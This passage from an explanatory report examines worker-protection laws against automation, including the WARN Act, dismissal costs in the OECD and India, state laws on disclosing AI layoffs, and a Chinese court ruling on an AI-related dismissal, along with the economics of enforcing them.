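IFP also cites airport trains and Honolulu's new metro, which run without drivers and had no existing workforce or fell outside section 13(c). But building a new automated line is much easier than converting an old one, and IFP itself expects a conversion to cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the delay comes from the law. GAO had the same problem in 1982, when it could not estimate the rule's cost because nobody knew what would have happened without it.

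The evidence on contracting out is stronger. In the 2001 survey, 46 per cent of agencies said the rule made it harder to hire outside firms to run regular routes. In 1980 the Labor Department withheld certification from a transit district in Eugene, Oregon, that wanted a contractor to refurbish its buses. The district changed the project to satisfy the union and estimated the lost savings at $500,000.

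### The airline workers' unfunded protection

When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it promised help to employees with at least four years' service at a regulated airline. The Treasury would make monthly payments to those who lost their jobs or took a pay cut because of deregulation. For ten years, any of them whom a regulated airline laid off would also have the first right to a vacancy in the same occupation at other airlines.

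Congress never voted any money for the payments. The Labor Department proposed rules for the hiring right in 1979 but did not complete them until 1983. A court struck those down on constitutional grounds, an appeals court disagreed, and the department reissued them in December 1985, when more than seven of the ten years had passed. Meanwhile, many airlines had refused to recognise any duty to hire. Ruling on the new rules in *Alaska Airlines, Inc. v. Brock*, Judge Gesell (1986) called the protection "an unfulfilled promise".

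The two parts of the programme also treated cause differently. Workers could receive payments only if their airline had gone bankrupt or cut its full-time staff by at least 7.5 per cent within a year, and the aviation regulator found that deregulation was the major cause. Congress dropped the test of cause for the hiring right, and Gesell observed that it was "more generous with the airlines' money than with the public's". The president of United Airlines had testified that nobody could separate the victims of deregulation from the victims of ordinary business trouble.

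In April 1995 an appeals court was still refusing requests to rehear a case Judge Williams had decided on the airline employee protection programme. Congress repealed the programme in 1998. The Department of Labor's *Airline Employee Protection Program* (2006) rescinded the programme's rules.

### Sixty days' notice

The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988 gave workers time to look for another job. Before it passed, about a third of establishments gave workers no notice before ending their jobs, according to GAO's 1987 report *Plant Closings*.

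The US Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988 applies to employers with 100 or more full-time workers. They must give 60 days' written notice of a plant closure that ends at least 50 jobs at one site. They must also give notice of a layoff without a closure if it affects at least 500 workers, or at least 50 who make up a third or more of the site's workforce. Notice goes to the workers or their union, the state and the local government. An employer can give less notice after a natural disaster, if it could not have foreseen the circumstances that led to the job losses, or if it was still trying to raise money to keep a plant open.

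The one-third rule exempts many large layoffs. In *Dislocated Workers*, GAO testimony to the Senate, Morra (1993) described a manufacturer that laid off 475 of its 1,700 workers without having to give notice, because they were only 28 per cent of the workforce.

Congress gave no agency the power to enforce the act. Workers have to sue in federal court, where they can recover up to 60 days' pay and benefits, less any notice or wages they received. A local government can claim up to $500 a day.

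This penalty has the same weakness as the English fines that equalled the overpayment. Suppose that a firm closes a plant with 200 workers who each earn $200 a day. Sixty calendar days contain about 42 working days, and most courts that had ruled on the matter by 2003 counted only those. The firm would owe

200 × $200 × 42 = $1.68 million

which is what it would have paid in wages during the notice period. If the work done in that time were worth half the wages, the firm would gain $840,000 by giving no notice. Breaking the law would then pay if the chance of losing in court were below 50 per cent. One appeals court counted all 60 days, which raises the penalty to $2.4 million and lowers the break-even chance to 35 per cent.

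The real chance was much lower. Morra knew of 66 lawsuits by December 1992, or about 17 a year since the act took effect. In just 11 states in 1990, GAO found 149 closures that appeared to need notice, and in about 80 of them (54 per cent) the employer had filed no notice with the state. Workers hesitated to sue because lawyers were expensive, the award was small and the outcome was uncertain. Local officials worried that suing would make their town look hostile to business.

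GAO's *The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act* (2003) repeated the exercise with national data for 2001:

| | Plant closures | Mass layoffs | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 1,253 | 7,097 | 8,350 |
| Apparently needing notice | 1,026 (82%) | 948 (13%) | 1,974 (24%) |
| Share of those with a notice | 46% | 26% | 36% |

About two-thirds of the notices came at least 60 days ahead, so workers got the full legal notice in only about a quarter of the cases that required it.

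Compliance was probably somewhat better than this. GAO had to match notices to unemployment statistics that do not record all the act's criteria. States received 5,349 notices that year, and only 717 matched an event that appeared to require one. Many of the others must have come from employers who gave notice voluntarily, but some may have been for events that the matching missed.

Employers could also skip the notice without owing damages. Some paid workers for the 60 days and sent them home, and others offered severance pay to workers who signed away their rights under the act. Those workers got some money, but the state lost its chance to visit the site and help them find jobs before they scattered.

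Morra suggested that Congress consider letting the Labor Department enforce the act. The Congressional Research Service (2007) describes bills that would have allowed the department to sue on workers' behalf, lengthened the notice period and raised the penalty. Congress did not pass them.

Notice itself seems cheap and useful. In GAO's 1993 survey, 61 per cent of employers had spent less than $500 on preparing notices, though 29 per cent reported lower productivity afterwards. Nearly half thought notice had helped their workers find new jobs sooner. Workers who leave before finding a job are hard to compare with those who do not, but Swedish researchers found a good natural experiment. Georgieff (2026), in *Recent trends in employment protection legislation*, a chapter of the OECD's annual employment report, cites their finding that longer notice led to less time out of work and higher pay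 in the next job. People also searched more effectively during notice than while unemployed.

### What dismissal costs in Europe

Most American employers can dismiss a worker for any reason that the law does not specifically forbid. European employers usually need a valid reason, and they owe notice and often severance pay. According to Georgieff, a worker with four years' service gets an average of 1.3 months' notice and 1.1 months' severance pay across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. His ratios imply about 2.7 months' notice and 3.7 months' severance pay after 20 years' service, and 0.8 and 0.3 months after nine months.

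An employer who dismisses a worker with 20 years' service pays about 6.4 months' wages, nearly six times as much as for a new recruit. Many laws also favour long-serving workers when a firm has to choose whom to dismiss. German employers must consider age, length of service, family obligations and disability.

These sums delay automation more than they prevent it. If a machine does the veteran's job at 70 per cent of the wage, it saves 3.6 months' pay a year, so the employer recovers the 6.4 months' pay in under two years. If the machine costs 10 per cent of the wage, that takes about seven months.

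Collective dismissals also take longer than individual ones. Since 1975 European law has required employers who plan them to consult workers' representatives and notify a public authority. Of the 36 OECD countries with data, 31 have stricter rules for collective dismissals than for individual ones, and the extra steps lengthen the average wait before notice can begin from 9 days to 30.

Economists largely agree that dismissal laws reduce both firing and hiring, but they disagree about the effect on the number of jobs. TUAC's *Employment Protection Works* (2026), a brief from the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD, argues that the two effects largely cancel out. Koman, Schaefer and colleagues (*New Working Paper*, University of Marburg, 2026) followed firms across the OECD as their countries' laws changed, and found that stricter laws made employment steadier when sales rose or fell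 but lowered it overall. Governments often change dismissal laws during recessions and alongside other reforms, so the finding of lower employment is less secure than the finding of steadier employment.

### India's permission rule

India required more than notice and severance pay. In 1976 Parliament amended the Industrial Disputes Act so that factories, mines and plantations with 300 or more workers needed government permission to lay off staff, dismiss them for lack of work or close. The threshold fell to 100 workers in 1984. If officials did not answer within 60 days, the employer could go ahead. A dismissal without permission had no legal force, so the worker could claim back wages, and the employer risked a month in prison.

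A requirement to get permission differed from a dismissal cost because an employer could not simply pay to dismiss a worker. Ministers had little to gain from approving job losses, and employers complained that ministers seldom approved them.

Indian states could also amend the act, which let Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess study its effects. In *Can Labor Regulation Hinder Economic Performance?* (2004), they scored each state's amendments as pro-worker (+1), neutral (0) or pro-employer (−1) and added up the scores over time. Between 1958 and 1992, states that moved in a pro-worker direction had lower output, employment and investment in registered factories, while output rose in the small workshops that the act did not cover. They estimated that West Bengal's registered factories would have produced 24 per cent more in 1990 without its pro-worker amendments.

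Aditya Bhattacharjea challenged the scoring in *Labour Market Regulation and Industrial Performance in India* (2006). Gujarat counted as a pro-worker state because of one amendment in 1973, which fined employers 50 rupees a day if they failed to nominate members to a joint management council. That fine could hardly have affected the cost of dismissing anyone. The scoring also gave a year's amendments the same score whether they were trivial or far-reaching, and ignored how courts and inspectors applied the law.

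A possibly more serious statistical problem is that the effect on output disappeared when Besley and Burgess allowed each state to have its own long-run growth trend. West Bengal may have been falling behind for other reasons. But if a bad law does its damage gradually, a state's trend may have absorbed some of the law's real effect. It is hard to tell the two explanations apart on this evidence.

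Comparing states in this way cannot measure the effect of the permission rule itself either, because the rule applied nationwide from the same date. In November 2025 a new labour code raised the threshold back to 300 workers.

### Ways round the rules

Temporary contracts are the most common way to avoid dismissal costs in Europe, because the job ends on a set date. Georgieff reports that about a third of OECD countries do not limit how many an employer can use in a row. Spanish law restricted temporary contracts, yet between 24 and 27 per cent of the country's employees were temporary from 2015 to 2021. A stricter reform took effect in 2022, and by 2024 the share was around 15 or 16 per cent. Enforcement is difficult because a temporary worker who sues may lose the chance of another contract.

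Indian factories used contractors in a similar way, because a contractor's workers usually did not count as the factory's own staff. Contract workers rose from about 16 per cent of the factory workforce in 2000–01 to about 28 per cent in 2015–16, according to the official survey of factories.

Firms can also stay small enough to escape a rule. Many French labour laws apply only from 50 employees, including a duty to draw up a plan to limit job losses before a large dismissal. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), found an unusual number of French firms just below that size. They estimated that the laws cost firms as much as a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. But Hsieh and Olken, in *The Missing "Missing Middle"* (2014), found no meaningful cluster of Indian firms just below 100 workers. This may be because Indian firms could use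 contract labour to grow without taking on many more protected workers.

American employers can avoid giving notice by spreading layoffs out. The WARN Act adds up smaller layoffs within 90 days unless the employer proves that they had separate causes. A firm with 150 workers that lays off 20 people three times within 90 days must therefore give notice, because the total is 60 people, or 40 per cent of its workers. If it spreads the same layoffs over nine months, it may owe no notice. Lawyers told GAO that some employers did this so skilfully that workers could not tell whether the firm had broken the law.

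### Do dismissal costs slow new technology?

Dismissal costs could push firms in either direction. A firm that cannot cheaply remove workers gains less from a machine that replaces them. But each new recruit also brings a possible dismissal cost, which makes a machine more attractive than hiring. For a worker who stays four years, the average OECD notice and severance pay add

2.4 ÷ 48 = 5 per cent

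to the wage bill. (The calculation treats notice as pure cost, although most people keep working through it.)

American court rulings allowed economists to test these ideas. From the 1970s, many state courts let workers sue over some dismissals. In 1977, for example, Massachusetts judges upheld an award to a salesman whose employer had avoided paying his full bonus by dismissing him after he won a $5 million order. States changed their rules at different times, so *Does Employment Protection Reduce Productivity?* (Autor, Kerr and Kugler, 2007) could compare factories before and after each change.

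After courts adopted these protections, fewer workers moved in and out of jobs and fewer new firms opened. Factories used more capital per worker, apparently because of the protections, but became less efficient at turning labour and capital into output. However, employment grew strongly, which the theory does not predict, and Autor and colleagues called their findings tentative.

Studies of AI suggest the opposite. Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used surveys of firms in 15 EU countries and 24 industries between 2021 and 2025. Countries differ in too many ways to compare directly, so they compared industries within each country. If strict dismissal laws discourage AI, they should do so most in industries with high job turnover. Cette and colleagues measured turnover with American data, which European laws could not have affected.

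High-turnover industries in countries with strict laws used less AI. A rise of one standard deviation in the combined measure of strictness and turnover was associated with a fall of 0.54 standard deviations in the share of firms using at least three AI technologies. The measure had no significant link with the share of firms using no AI. Strict laws therefore seem to limit how widely a firm uses AI more than whether it starts using it.

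Canton's *Employment protection, adjustment costs, and technology adoption* (2026) also found, in a survey of individual firms, that stricter laws were associated with less use of AI and of other technologies that require a firm to reorganise its workforce. The link was weaker for digital tools that firms can add one at a time and strongest among large established firms.

TUAC rejects the idea that job protection explains Europe's lag behind the United States. It blames fragmented capital markets and scarce venture capital, and notes that countries with very different dismissal laws invest similarly little in AI. These are good reasons to doubt that dismissal law explains much of the investment gap, but they do not rebut the findings of Cette and colleagues, who compared AI use across industries within the same country. All these findings are correlations, and less AI does not necessarily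 mean that more people kept their jobs.

Autor's result and the AI results may both be right. A factory can add equipment as its staff retire, but using AI across many departments may mean moving or dismissing people quickly. The machines firms bought in the 1980s were also different from AI.

Weaker protection can raise productivity without helping workers. TUAC cites an OECD study of Italy's 2015 reform, which reduced protection in firms with more than 15 employees. Productivity in those firms rose by an average of 1 per cent a year over the next five years, while workers' share of income fell by up to 0.7 per cent.

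### The people who never get hired

Dismissal laws protect people who already have jobs. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) compared German regions whose industries bought many industrial robots between 1994 and 2014 with regions whose industries bought few. Robots reduced manufacturing employment, but growth in business services made up for the lost jobs.

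Manufacturing workers in the exposed industries were no more likely to lose their jobs. They stayed with their employers, and many moved to a different occupation at the same workplace. All the decline in manufacturing jobs came from firms hiring fewer young people. Since total employment held up, many of the young people who missed out on factory careers probably found work in services.

Dauth and colleagues did not test whether dismissal law caused this pattern. German workers also have strong unions and elected works councils that negotiate over redundancies. Acemoglu and Restrepo, in *Robots and Jobs* (2020), found that robots reduced overall employment in the more exposed parts of the United States, where dismissal is easier than in Germany. The contrast fits the view that German institutions protected existing workers, though German manufacturers were also selling more abroad.

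Britain's dock register had likewise protected the men on it but not the jobs. The Paris metro avoided layoffs partly by closing Line 1 to new drivers. When Miami replaced some bus routes with an automated train in 1986, it instead guaranteed the bus drivers jobs as technicians and station monitors. A county review in 2001 found that the train still had too many staff.

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a job market with 250 positions to separate the effects of dismissals and hiring. Firms can take on AI workers at 70 per cent of the human wage. When firms can dismiss people at moderate cost, the arrival of AI leaves 12.2 fewer people in work. A ban on dismissals cuts the loss to 5.0, a reduction of about 59 per cent. Some loss remains because AI still fills some of the vacancies. The size of the reduction depends on the simulation's assumptions, including that AI applies for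 jobs several times as often as people do. If AI filled more of the vacancies, the ban would prevent a smaller share of the losses.

Someone who is never hired has no dismissal to challenge and may never learn that the job existed. The WARN Act does not count voluntary departures or retirements as job losses, so it does not require a firm to give notice when 200 workers quit or retire and software takes over their work.

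## Laws on AI layoffs, 2025–2026

American employers blamed AI for 142,393 of the job cuts they announced between January and November 2026, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. That was 160 per cent more than the 54,694 in the same months of 2025 (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). AI's share of all announced cuts rose from 5 to 21 per cent. A few American states responded with laws that require employers to report AI layoffs but do not limit them. Chinese courts ruled on whether AI can justify a dismissal.

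AI's share of announced job cuts rose partly because cuts for other reasons fell. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, counts 692,510 cuts for all causes in the eleven months, 41 per cent below 2025. More than half of that drop came from government, where announced cuts fell by 92 per cent to 23,794. Employers' hiring plans rose 36 per cent on the year.

The AI cuts are small by the standard of earlier shocks. They equal less than 0.1 per cent of the roughly 160 million jobs in the United States. Official surveys there normally record more than 1.5 million layoffs and dismissals a month. Unemployment was 4.1 per cent in October, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

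Announced cuts are only a rough guide to actual job losses. In November Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030. Makers of consumer products announced 16,807 cuts that month, their highest monthly total since at least 2012, and this plan probably accounts for much of it. Jobs that will disappear over several years can enter the count in a single month. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on the same figures, puts November's AI cuts at 20,992, more than 16 times October's.

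Employers may also cite AI because investors tend to welcome news that a company is saving money with new technology, and because admitting that they hired too many people is less flattering. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that Challenger's firm and Lightcast, a labour-market data company, want employers who cite AI to name the work it changes.

Researchers can compare occupations heavily exposed to AI with others instead of relying on employers' explanations. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young…* (2026), by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France since late 2022 had fallen more in exposed occupations, but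 total headcount had not discernibly fallen. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

The Canadian result suggests that comparing jobs by their exposure to AI can mislead. Software companies, for example, hired heavily in 2021 and cut back when interest rates rose. Because their jobs are among the most exposed to AI, the comparison could attribute some of that decline to AI. The French result resembles what happened in German manufacturing when robots arrived, where employers also hired fewer young people and kept the staff they had. If AI works the same way, a law about layoffs will miss most of its effect.

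### New York's unticked box

New York was the first state to act. In January 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul announced that employers would have to disclose AI's role in layoffs. Clark and Foreman, in *Governor Hochul Seeks to Expand New York WARN Notice Requirements*, report that she wanted data on how AI was affecting workers. She did not need a new statute, because New York already had its own version of the federal WARN Act and the state labour department could change the notice form.

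Since March 2025, New York's WARN notice form has included a box for layoffs to which "technological innovation or automation" contributed. An employer who ticks it must name the technology. Gutstein and Uddin (2025) explain in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* that employers must give 90 days' notice, compared with 60 under federal law. The requirement covers plant closings, layoffs of 250 or more full-time workers within 30 days and some smaller cuts.

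By the end of January 2026, more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had ticked the box. HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026) lists Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley among them, all of which had talked publicly about adopting AI tools. National Law Review reported that the count was still zero a little over a year after the change. In December 2026 Giella again reported no notices citing AI, but she gave the period as "the year since" the change, so she may have been repeating the spring count.

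One possibility is that none of these companies was replacing workers with AI. Announcements from the same months allow a rough test. In 2025 employers nationwide attributed 4.7 per cent of job cuts to AI. If 4.7 per cent of the companies filing in New York had also been cutting jobs because of AI, and had all said so, the chance of seeing no ticks among 160 companies would be

(1 − 0.047)^160 ≈ 0.0005, or about 1 in 2,000

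But the 4.7 per cent is a share of jobs, not of companies, and a few large technology firms may account for most of those jobs. If only one company in a hundred was making AI cuts, the chance that no company would tick the box rises to 20 per cent. The early result is therefore weaker evidence of concealment than it looks. The evidence would be much stronger if no company had ticked the box by the end of 2026, after a year in which employers blamed AI for a fifth of all announced cuts.

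Because of how the question is worded, employers can honestly answer no even when AI made a layoff possible. Suppose a bank gives its analysts an AI tool, finds that each can cover more clients, and dismisses 300 people when trading is slow. The tool made the cut possible and the slump triggered it, so a manager could fairly answer yes or no. Gutstein and Uddin call the checkbox mandatory, but Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, wants guidance on what counts and whether employers have to answer at all. He expects the checkbox to mean little until that guidance exists.

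Employers also have a reason not to admit that they are replacing people with software. Briefly's *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York* mentions the harm this could do to their reputation. It also notes that companies can take decades to reorganise around a new technology, which makes it hard even for economists to trace layoffs to it.

Employers probably leave the box on the public form blank more because of reputation and vague wording than because there are no AI layoffs at all. An employer may gain from telling investors about AI savings, but gains nothing by ticking the box and appears to risk no fine for leaving it blank.

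### What the newer laws require

According to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators wanted more than the existing layoff notices because employers were citing AI more often. State law did not require employers to say when AI or automation was the cause of a layoff. Connecticut's legislature addressed the same gap in 2026, New York's passed a broader bill, and members of Congress had already proposed a national version.

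| Law | Who must report | What they must disclose | Penalty and enforcer | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York WARN form | Employers filing state layoff notices | Whether technology or automation contributed, and which kind | No separate fine identified; state labour department | In use since March 2025 |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Employers filing federal WARN notices in the state | Whether the layoffs are related to AI or another technological change | No separate fine identified; state labour department | In force since 1 October 2026 |
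| California SB 951 | Sites with 75 or more workers that lay off 50 within 30 days, close or move 100 miles | Jobs lost to AI or automation, the tasks it will take over and the type of system | Up to $500 a day; mainly lawsuits by workers, unions and local governments | Signed; in force in 2027 |
| New York AI Labor Information Act | Firms with more than 50 employees, and all listed companies | Yearly estimates of jobs and hours lost, gained and left unfilled because of AI | $500 a day for not reporting; state labour department | Passed by the legislature; no signature reported |
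| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Companies and federal agencies | AI-related layoffs, hiring, unfilled posts and retraining | None reported; US Department of Labor would collect the reports | Before Congress |

California's SB 951 began as a much stronger bill. According to the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 951* (2026), Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes's March 2026 version required 90 days' notice of technological displacement and barred employers from discharging the affected workers during that time. Employers would also have had to tell the state when they stopped hiring for a job because of AI. Later versions weakened the bill, as the summaries in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) show. Legislators changed the threshold, which had been 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was less. They also cut the notice period to 60 days and removed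 a provision giving displaced workers at larger employers first claim on other jobs there.

They also removed the duty to report hiring halts, with its $500-a-day fine, and a clause that let the state's labour commissioner enforce the new notices. Cost may have been one reason. The state's employment department expected an earlier version of the bill to cost $1.8 million to set up and at least $400,000 a year to run, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 951* (2026).

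The remaining act adds information to a notice that employers already had to give. GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026) reproduces the text that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September. The act applies when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff, closure or relocation "in whole or in substantial part". The employer must put the sentence "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top of the notice. The employment department must publish a summary of these notices and a statewide total every quarter.

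Giella reports that the act takes effect in July 2027. But the signed text sets no start date, and California laws without one normally take effect on 1 January of the following year. Employers might therefore need to comply six months earlier.

The only hiring provision left in California's act requires the employment department to report to the legislature by 1 January 2028. The act defines a "technological cessation in hiring" as the permanent end of hiring for an occupation or position because of AI or other automation, even if the people already doing the job stay. The department may recommend requiring public notice in such cases. The hiring provision expires a year after the report is due.

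Connecticut's test is looser than California's. Public Act 26-15, which Governor Ned Lamont signed in the first half of 2026, requires employers to disclose whether layoffs are "related to the employer's use of artificial intelligence or another technological change" (quoted in Law and the Workplace, *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law*, 2026). A lawyer writing in the National Law Review reads this as covering any layoff to which the technology contributed. The bank in the earlier example would probably have to disclose the link in Connecticut, but might avoid this in California by arguing that the slump was the main cause.

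Connecticut's disclosure duty arises only when federal law requires a layoff notice, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, so it has the same gaps as the 1988 act. Employers make the disclosure to the state labour department, and workers may never see it, so it is unclear who would sue if it was false.

Like the federal bill, New York's second measure, the AI Labor Information Act, would require employers to count jobs they decided not to fill. The New York State Senate's *S8706B* includes positions left empty "due in full or in part" to AI. Employers would also have to estimate how many people they had hired because of AI. They would report by 1 March each year, according to the National Law Review. The labour department would publish an analysis by sector, region and size of business.

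New York's AI Labor Information Act passed the state Senate by 38 votes to 22 and the Assembly by 105 to 35 in June 2026 (Post-Journal, *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*, 2026). In late August its sponsors were still pressing Governor Hochul to sign it (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026). By 23 November she had acted on a batch of 61 other bills and vetoed 21, including one requiring warnings that generative AI may be inaccurate (Clark, *Full list*, 2026). The act does not appear in Giella's 3 December survey of state laws, so Hochul had probably not signed it by then. New York governors often sign bills late in the year in exchange for changes that the legislature passes afterwards.

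Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the federal bill in 2025, and three House members introduced their own version in June 2026. The US Department of Labor would compile employers' reports into a public report. In September, New Jersey state senator Andrew Zwicker proposed combining a reporting duty with rewards for companies that retrain workers (Bergeron, 2026, *Zwicker pitches AI jobs bill*).

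### What $500 a day can enforce

Obeying a disclosure law costs an employer much less than obeying a ban on machines. A company that replaces 200 workers who each earn $50,000 a year saves $10 million a year before the cost of the software, and it still keeps that saving after filling in the form. Under the formula from the first section, breaking a law pays if G > p × F. For a disclosure law, the gain G is only the staff time and embarrassment the company avoids by not reporting.

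The New York bill would probably get most companies to file. Suppose that an annual report costs a company $20,000 to prepare, and that it would pay another $50,000 to keep its figures from the state. A company that ignored the law for a whole year would owe

$500 × 365 = $182,500

An employer would save money by breaking the law only if the chance of a fine were below 38 per cent (70,000 ÷ 182,500). The actual chance could be close to 100 per cent, because the state already has payroll records showing which employers have more than 50 workers, and a clerk can compare that list with the reports received.

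False reports are harder to detect than missing ones. State senator George Borrello, who voted against the bill, described the $500 as a fine on companies that do not submit a report. He also asked how anyone could know that AI had affected a job, and gave the example of using ChatGPT to make an advertisement instead of hiring someone. A company that falsely reports no effect has still filed on time, so it would avoid that fine. To disprove its report, an official would need to reconstruct why managers cut particular posts or left them unfilled. With p near zero, even a small gain from concealment outweighs the risk.

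California's fine is weaker still for large layoffs, because it does not depend on the number of workers. Take an employer who gives 60 days' notice of a layoff but leaves out the AI section. If a court treats this as a breach on every one of those days, the maximum fine is

$500 × 60 = $30,000

The $30,000 fine works out to $600 a worker in a layoff of 50 people and $6 a worker in a layoff of 5,000. The existing law also makes employers who give no notice pay each worker up to 60 days' wages and medical costs. But workers who received an incomplete notice would normally have worked and been paid for those 60 days, so they would have little or no lost pay to claim. An employer willing to pay more than $30,000 to avoid the publicity would gain by leaving out the section, even if he was certain to be caught. It is also unclear whether the fine applies to incomplete notices at all.

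The best chance of catching false answers is to compare the notices with what companies tell their shareholders. If a chief executive announces that AI will let the company cut a fifth of its staff, that is evidence against a notice that omits AI. A state official could match such announcements to the notices every quarter at little cost, much as Challenger's researchers already do. This would work mainly for large listed companies, because a private firm with 80 workers rarely explains its layoffs publicly.

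Even a little dishonesty could do some harm if lawmakers trust the published totals. A quarterly report showing no AI layoffs would be as ambiguous as a medieval court roll with no prosecutions.

### Cuts that need no notice

Employers can easily avoid California's notice requirement by laying off fewer than 50 people in any 30 days. An employer with 3,000 workers at one site could dismiss 49 people every month, or 588 in a year, without giving notice. The 147 people dismissed in any 90 days would also fall below the federal thresholds.

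A more patient employer can shrink its workforce without dismissing anyone. If 7 per cent of a company's staff leave each year and it replaces none of them, its workforce will shrink by about a quarter in four years (0.93⁴ = 0.75). That is about the size and speed of the cut Procter & Gamble announced for its product-supply workforce. Many large employers lose more than 7 per cent of their staff a year. The New York and federal bills would cover such cuts by requiring employers to report unfilled posts, but the reports would again depend on managers being honest about why they left the posts empty.

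California also keeps the notice law's usual exceptions for staff hired on the understanding that their work was seasonal, and for film and broadcasting workers hired for one project. AI may well affect the work of some of these people. A studio that needs fewer animators, for example, can hire fewer for its next film without giving notice.

### Laws on AI that makes the decision

Several similar-sounding laws passed in the same months instead regulate how employers use software to choose whom to hire, discipline or dismiss. *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* (Dent, 2026) reports on one of them. The California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026), written by an opponent, covers SB 947, on automated decisions, and a separate bill on monitoring employees. Most of Connecticut's act also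 regulates employers' use of such software. From October 2027, employers there will have to tell people before using these tools to make decisions about them, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Frances Green Authors Article in Databird Business Journal*.

These laws target bias and error. They may stop a program from selecting older workers for redundancy, and they can give someone a way to challenge a mistake, but they do not protect the job itself. A manager can satisfy a rule that a human must make the decision by personally reviewing every case, and then replace a whole department with AI.

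Confusing the two also makes protection look stronger than it is. When Newsom signed California's measures, Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the state's union federation, praised "four first-in-the-nation bills". Only one of them, SB 951, deals with displacement, and it does not limit how many people employers can displace.

### The Hangzhou ruling

Chinese courts have gone further by ruling on the dismissal itself. *Surge in AI-related court cases* (Zhang, 2026) describes the best-known case, that of Zhou, who checked the accuracy of AI models' answers for a financial technology company in Hangzhou. The company told him that AI could replace him and offered him a lower post at lower pay. He refused, and it dismissed him.

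China's Labour Contract Law, in force since 2008, allows dismissal only on listed grounds. An employer can dismiss a worker who has done nothing wrong if a "material change in objective circumstances" makes the contract impossible to carry out and the two sides fail to agree on new terms. The company's offer of a worse job looks like an attempt to meet the second condition. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court held that replacing Zhou to save money was not such a change. It said employers "cannot shift the financial burden and risks" of new technology onto their staff.

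The reasoning depends on whether the employer chose the change. A company decides for itself to buy software, whereas a flood that destroys its factory is outside its control. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a company whose rivals have all adopted AI may have to do the same or close. A court might find it harder to call the decision a free choice if the employer is near bankruptcy.

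The Hangzhou court called its judgment an "exemplary case" that could guide later ones, but the judgment does not bind other Chinese courts as a precedent would bind American ones. Zhang also reports that lawyers are concerned about China's continued lack of a unified AI law, which leaves judges to apply older statutes to a growing number of disputes.

The remedy for unlawful dismissal is mostly money. Under the Labour Contract Law, severance pay is normally one month's wages for each year of service. A worker whom the employer dismissed unlawfully can ask for the job back or take double severance. For someone with four years' service, a lawful dismissal with a month's pay in place of notice costs the employer

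4 + 1 = 5 months' wages

and an unlawful one costs 4 × 2 = 8. If AI does the job at 70 per cent of the wage, the employer recovers the larger sum in about 27 months instead of 17. If AI costs only 10 per cent of the wage, it takes about nine months instead of six. Like dismissal costs in Europe, the ruling delays replacement, and the delay shrinks as AI gets cheaper. A worker who insists on getting the job back could hold out for longer, though few people want to return to an employer they have just sued.

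Enforcement in cases like Zhou's has an advantage that the American disclosure laws lack, because the person who knows about the breach also gains from reporting it, and the compensation is large enough to be worth claiming. Zhou's employer also helped his case by telling him that AI could do his work. A more careful employer would say that his performance had slipped or that the project had ended, and leave him to prove otherwise. American employers who must now cite AI in a public notice could start giving other reasons too.

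The ruling helps less if the worker accepts the worse offer. A worker who agrees to a 30 per cent pay cut saves the employer as much as replacing him with AI at 70 per cent of his wage would, and the employer pays no severance. Workers with savings or good prospects can refuse, as Zhou did. Pak (2026) reports in *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* that workers remain anxious despite the rulings, because the economy is sluggish and the country's top leaders are pushing AI adoption. A worker who expects to spend months looking for a job may accept lower pay rather than bring a lawsuit he would probably win.

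The decision also does not stop mass layoffs. Another article of the same law lets a company that has introduced a major technological innovation cut 20 or more people, or a tenth of its staff, if it still needs to cut jobs after changing their contracts. It must explain the plan to the union or all staff 30 days ahead, report it to the local labour authorities and pay severance at the ordinary rate. An employer may therefore be able to replace a whole department with AI legally, even though replacing one checker to save money breaks the law.

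## Proposals to tax, slow or restrict AI at work

Disclosure laws do not limit how many workers employers can replace. Some legislators want to go further and tax AI or keep it out of particular jobs. Several economists who expect automation to make most people richer in the end also favour slowing it for a time.

### Why slower adoption might help

An employer can install a machine much faster than workers can change careers. Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, calculate a temporary tax to ease the transition. They treat each kind of job as an island. A machine that gets cheaper every year arrives on some islands, where workers can keep their jobs only by accepting a wage no higher than the machine's cost. Real wages rise on the other islands. If a clerk earns $100 a day and software can do the work for $80, the clerk's wage falls to $80. A 10 per cent tax on the software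 would hold the wage at $88.

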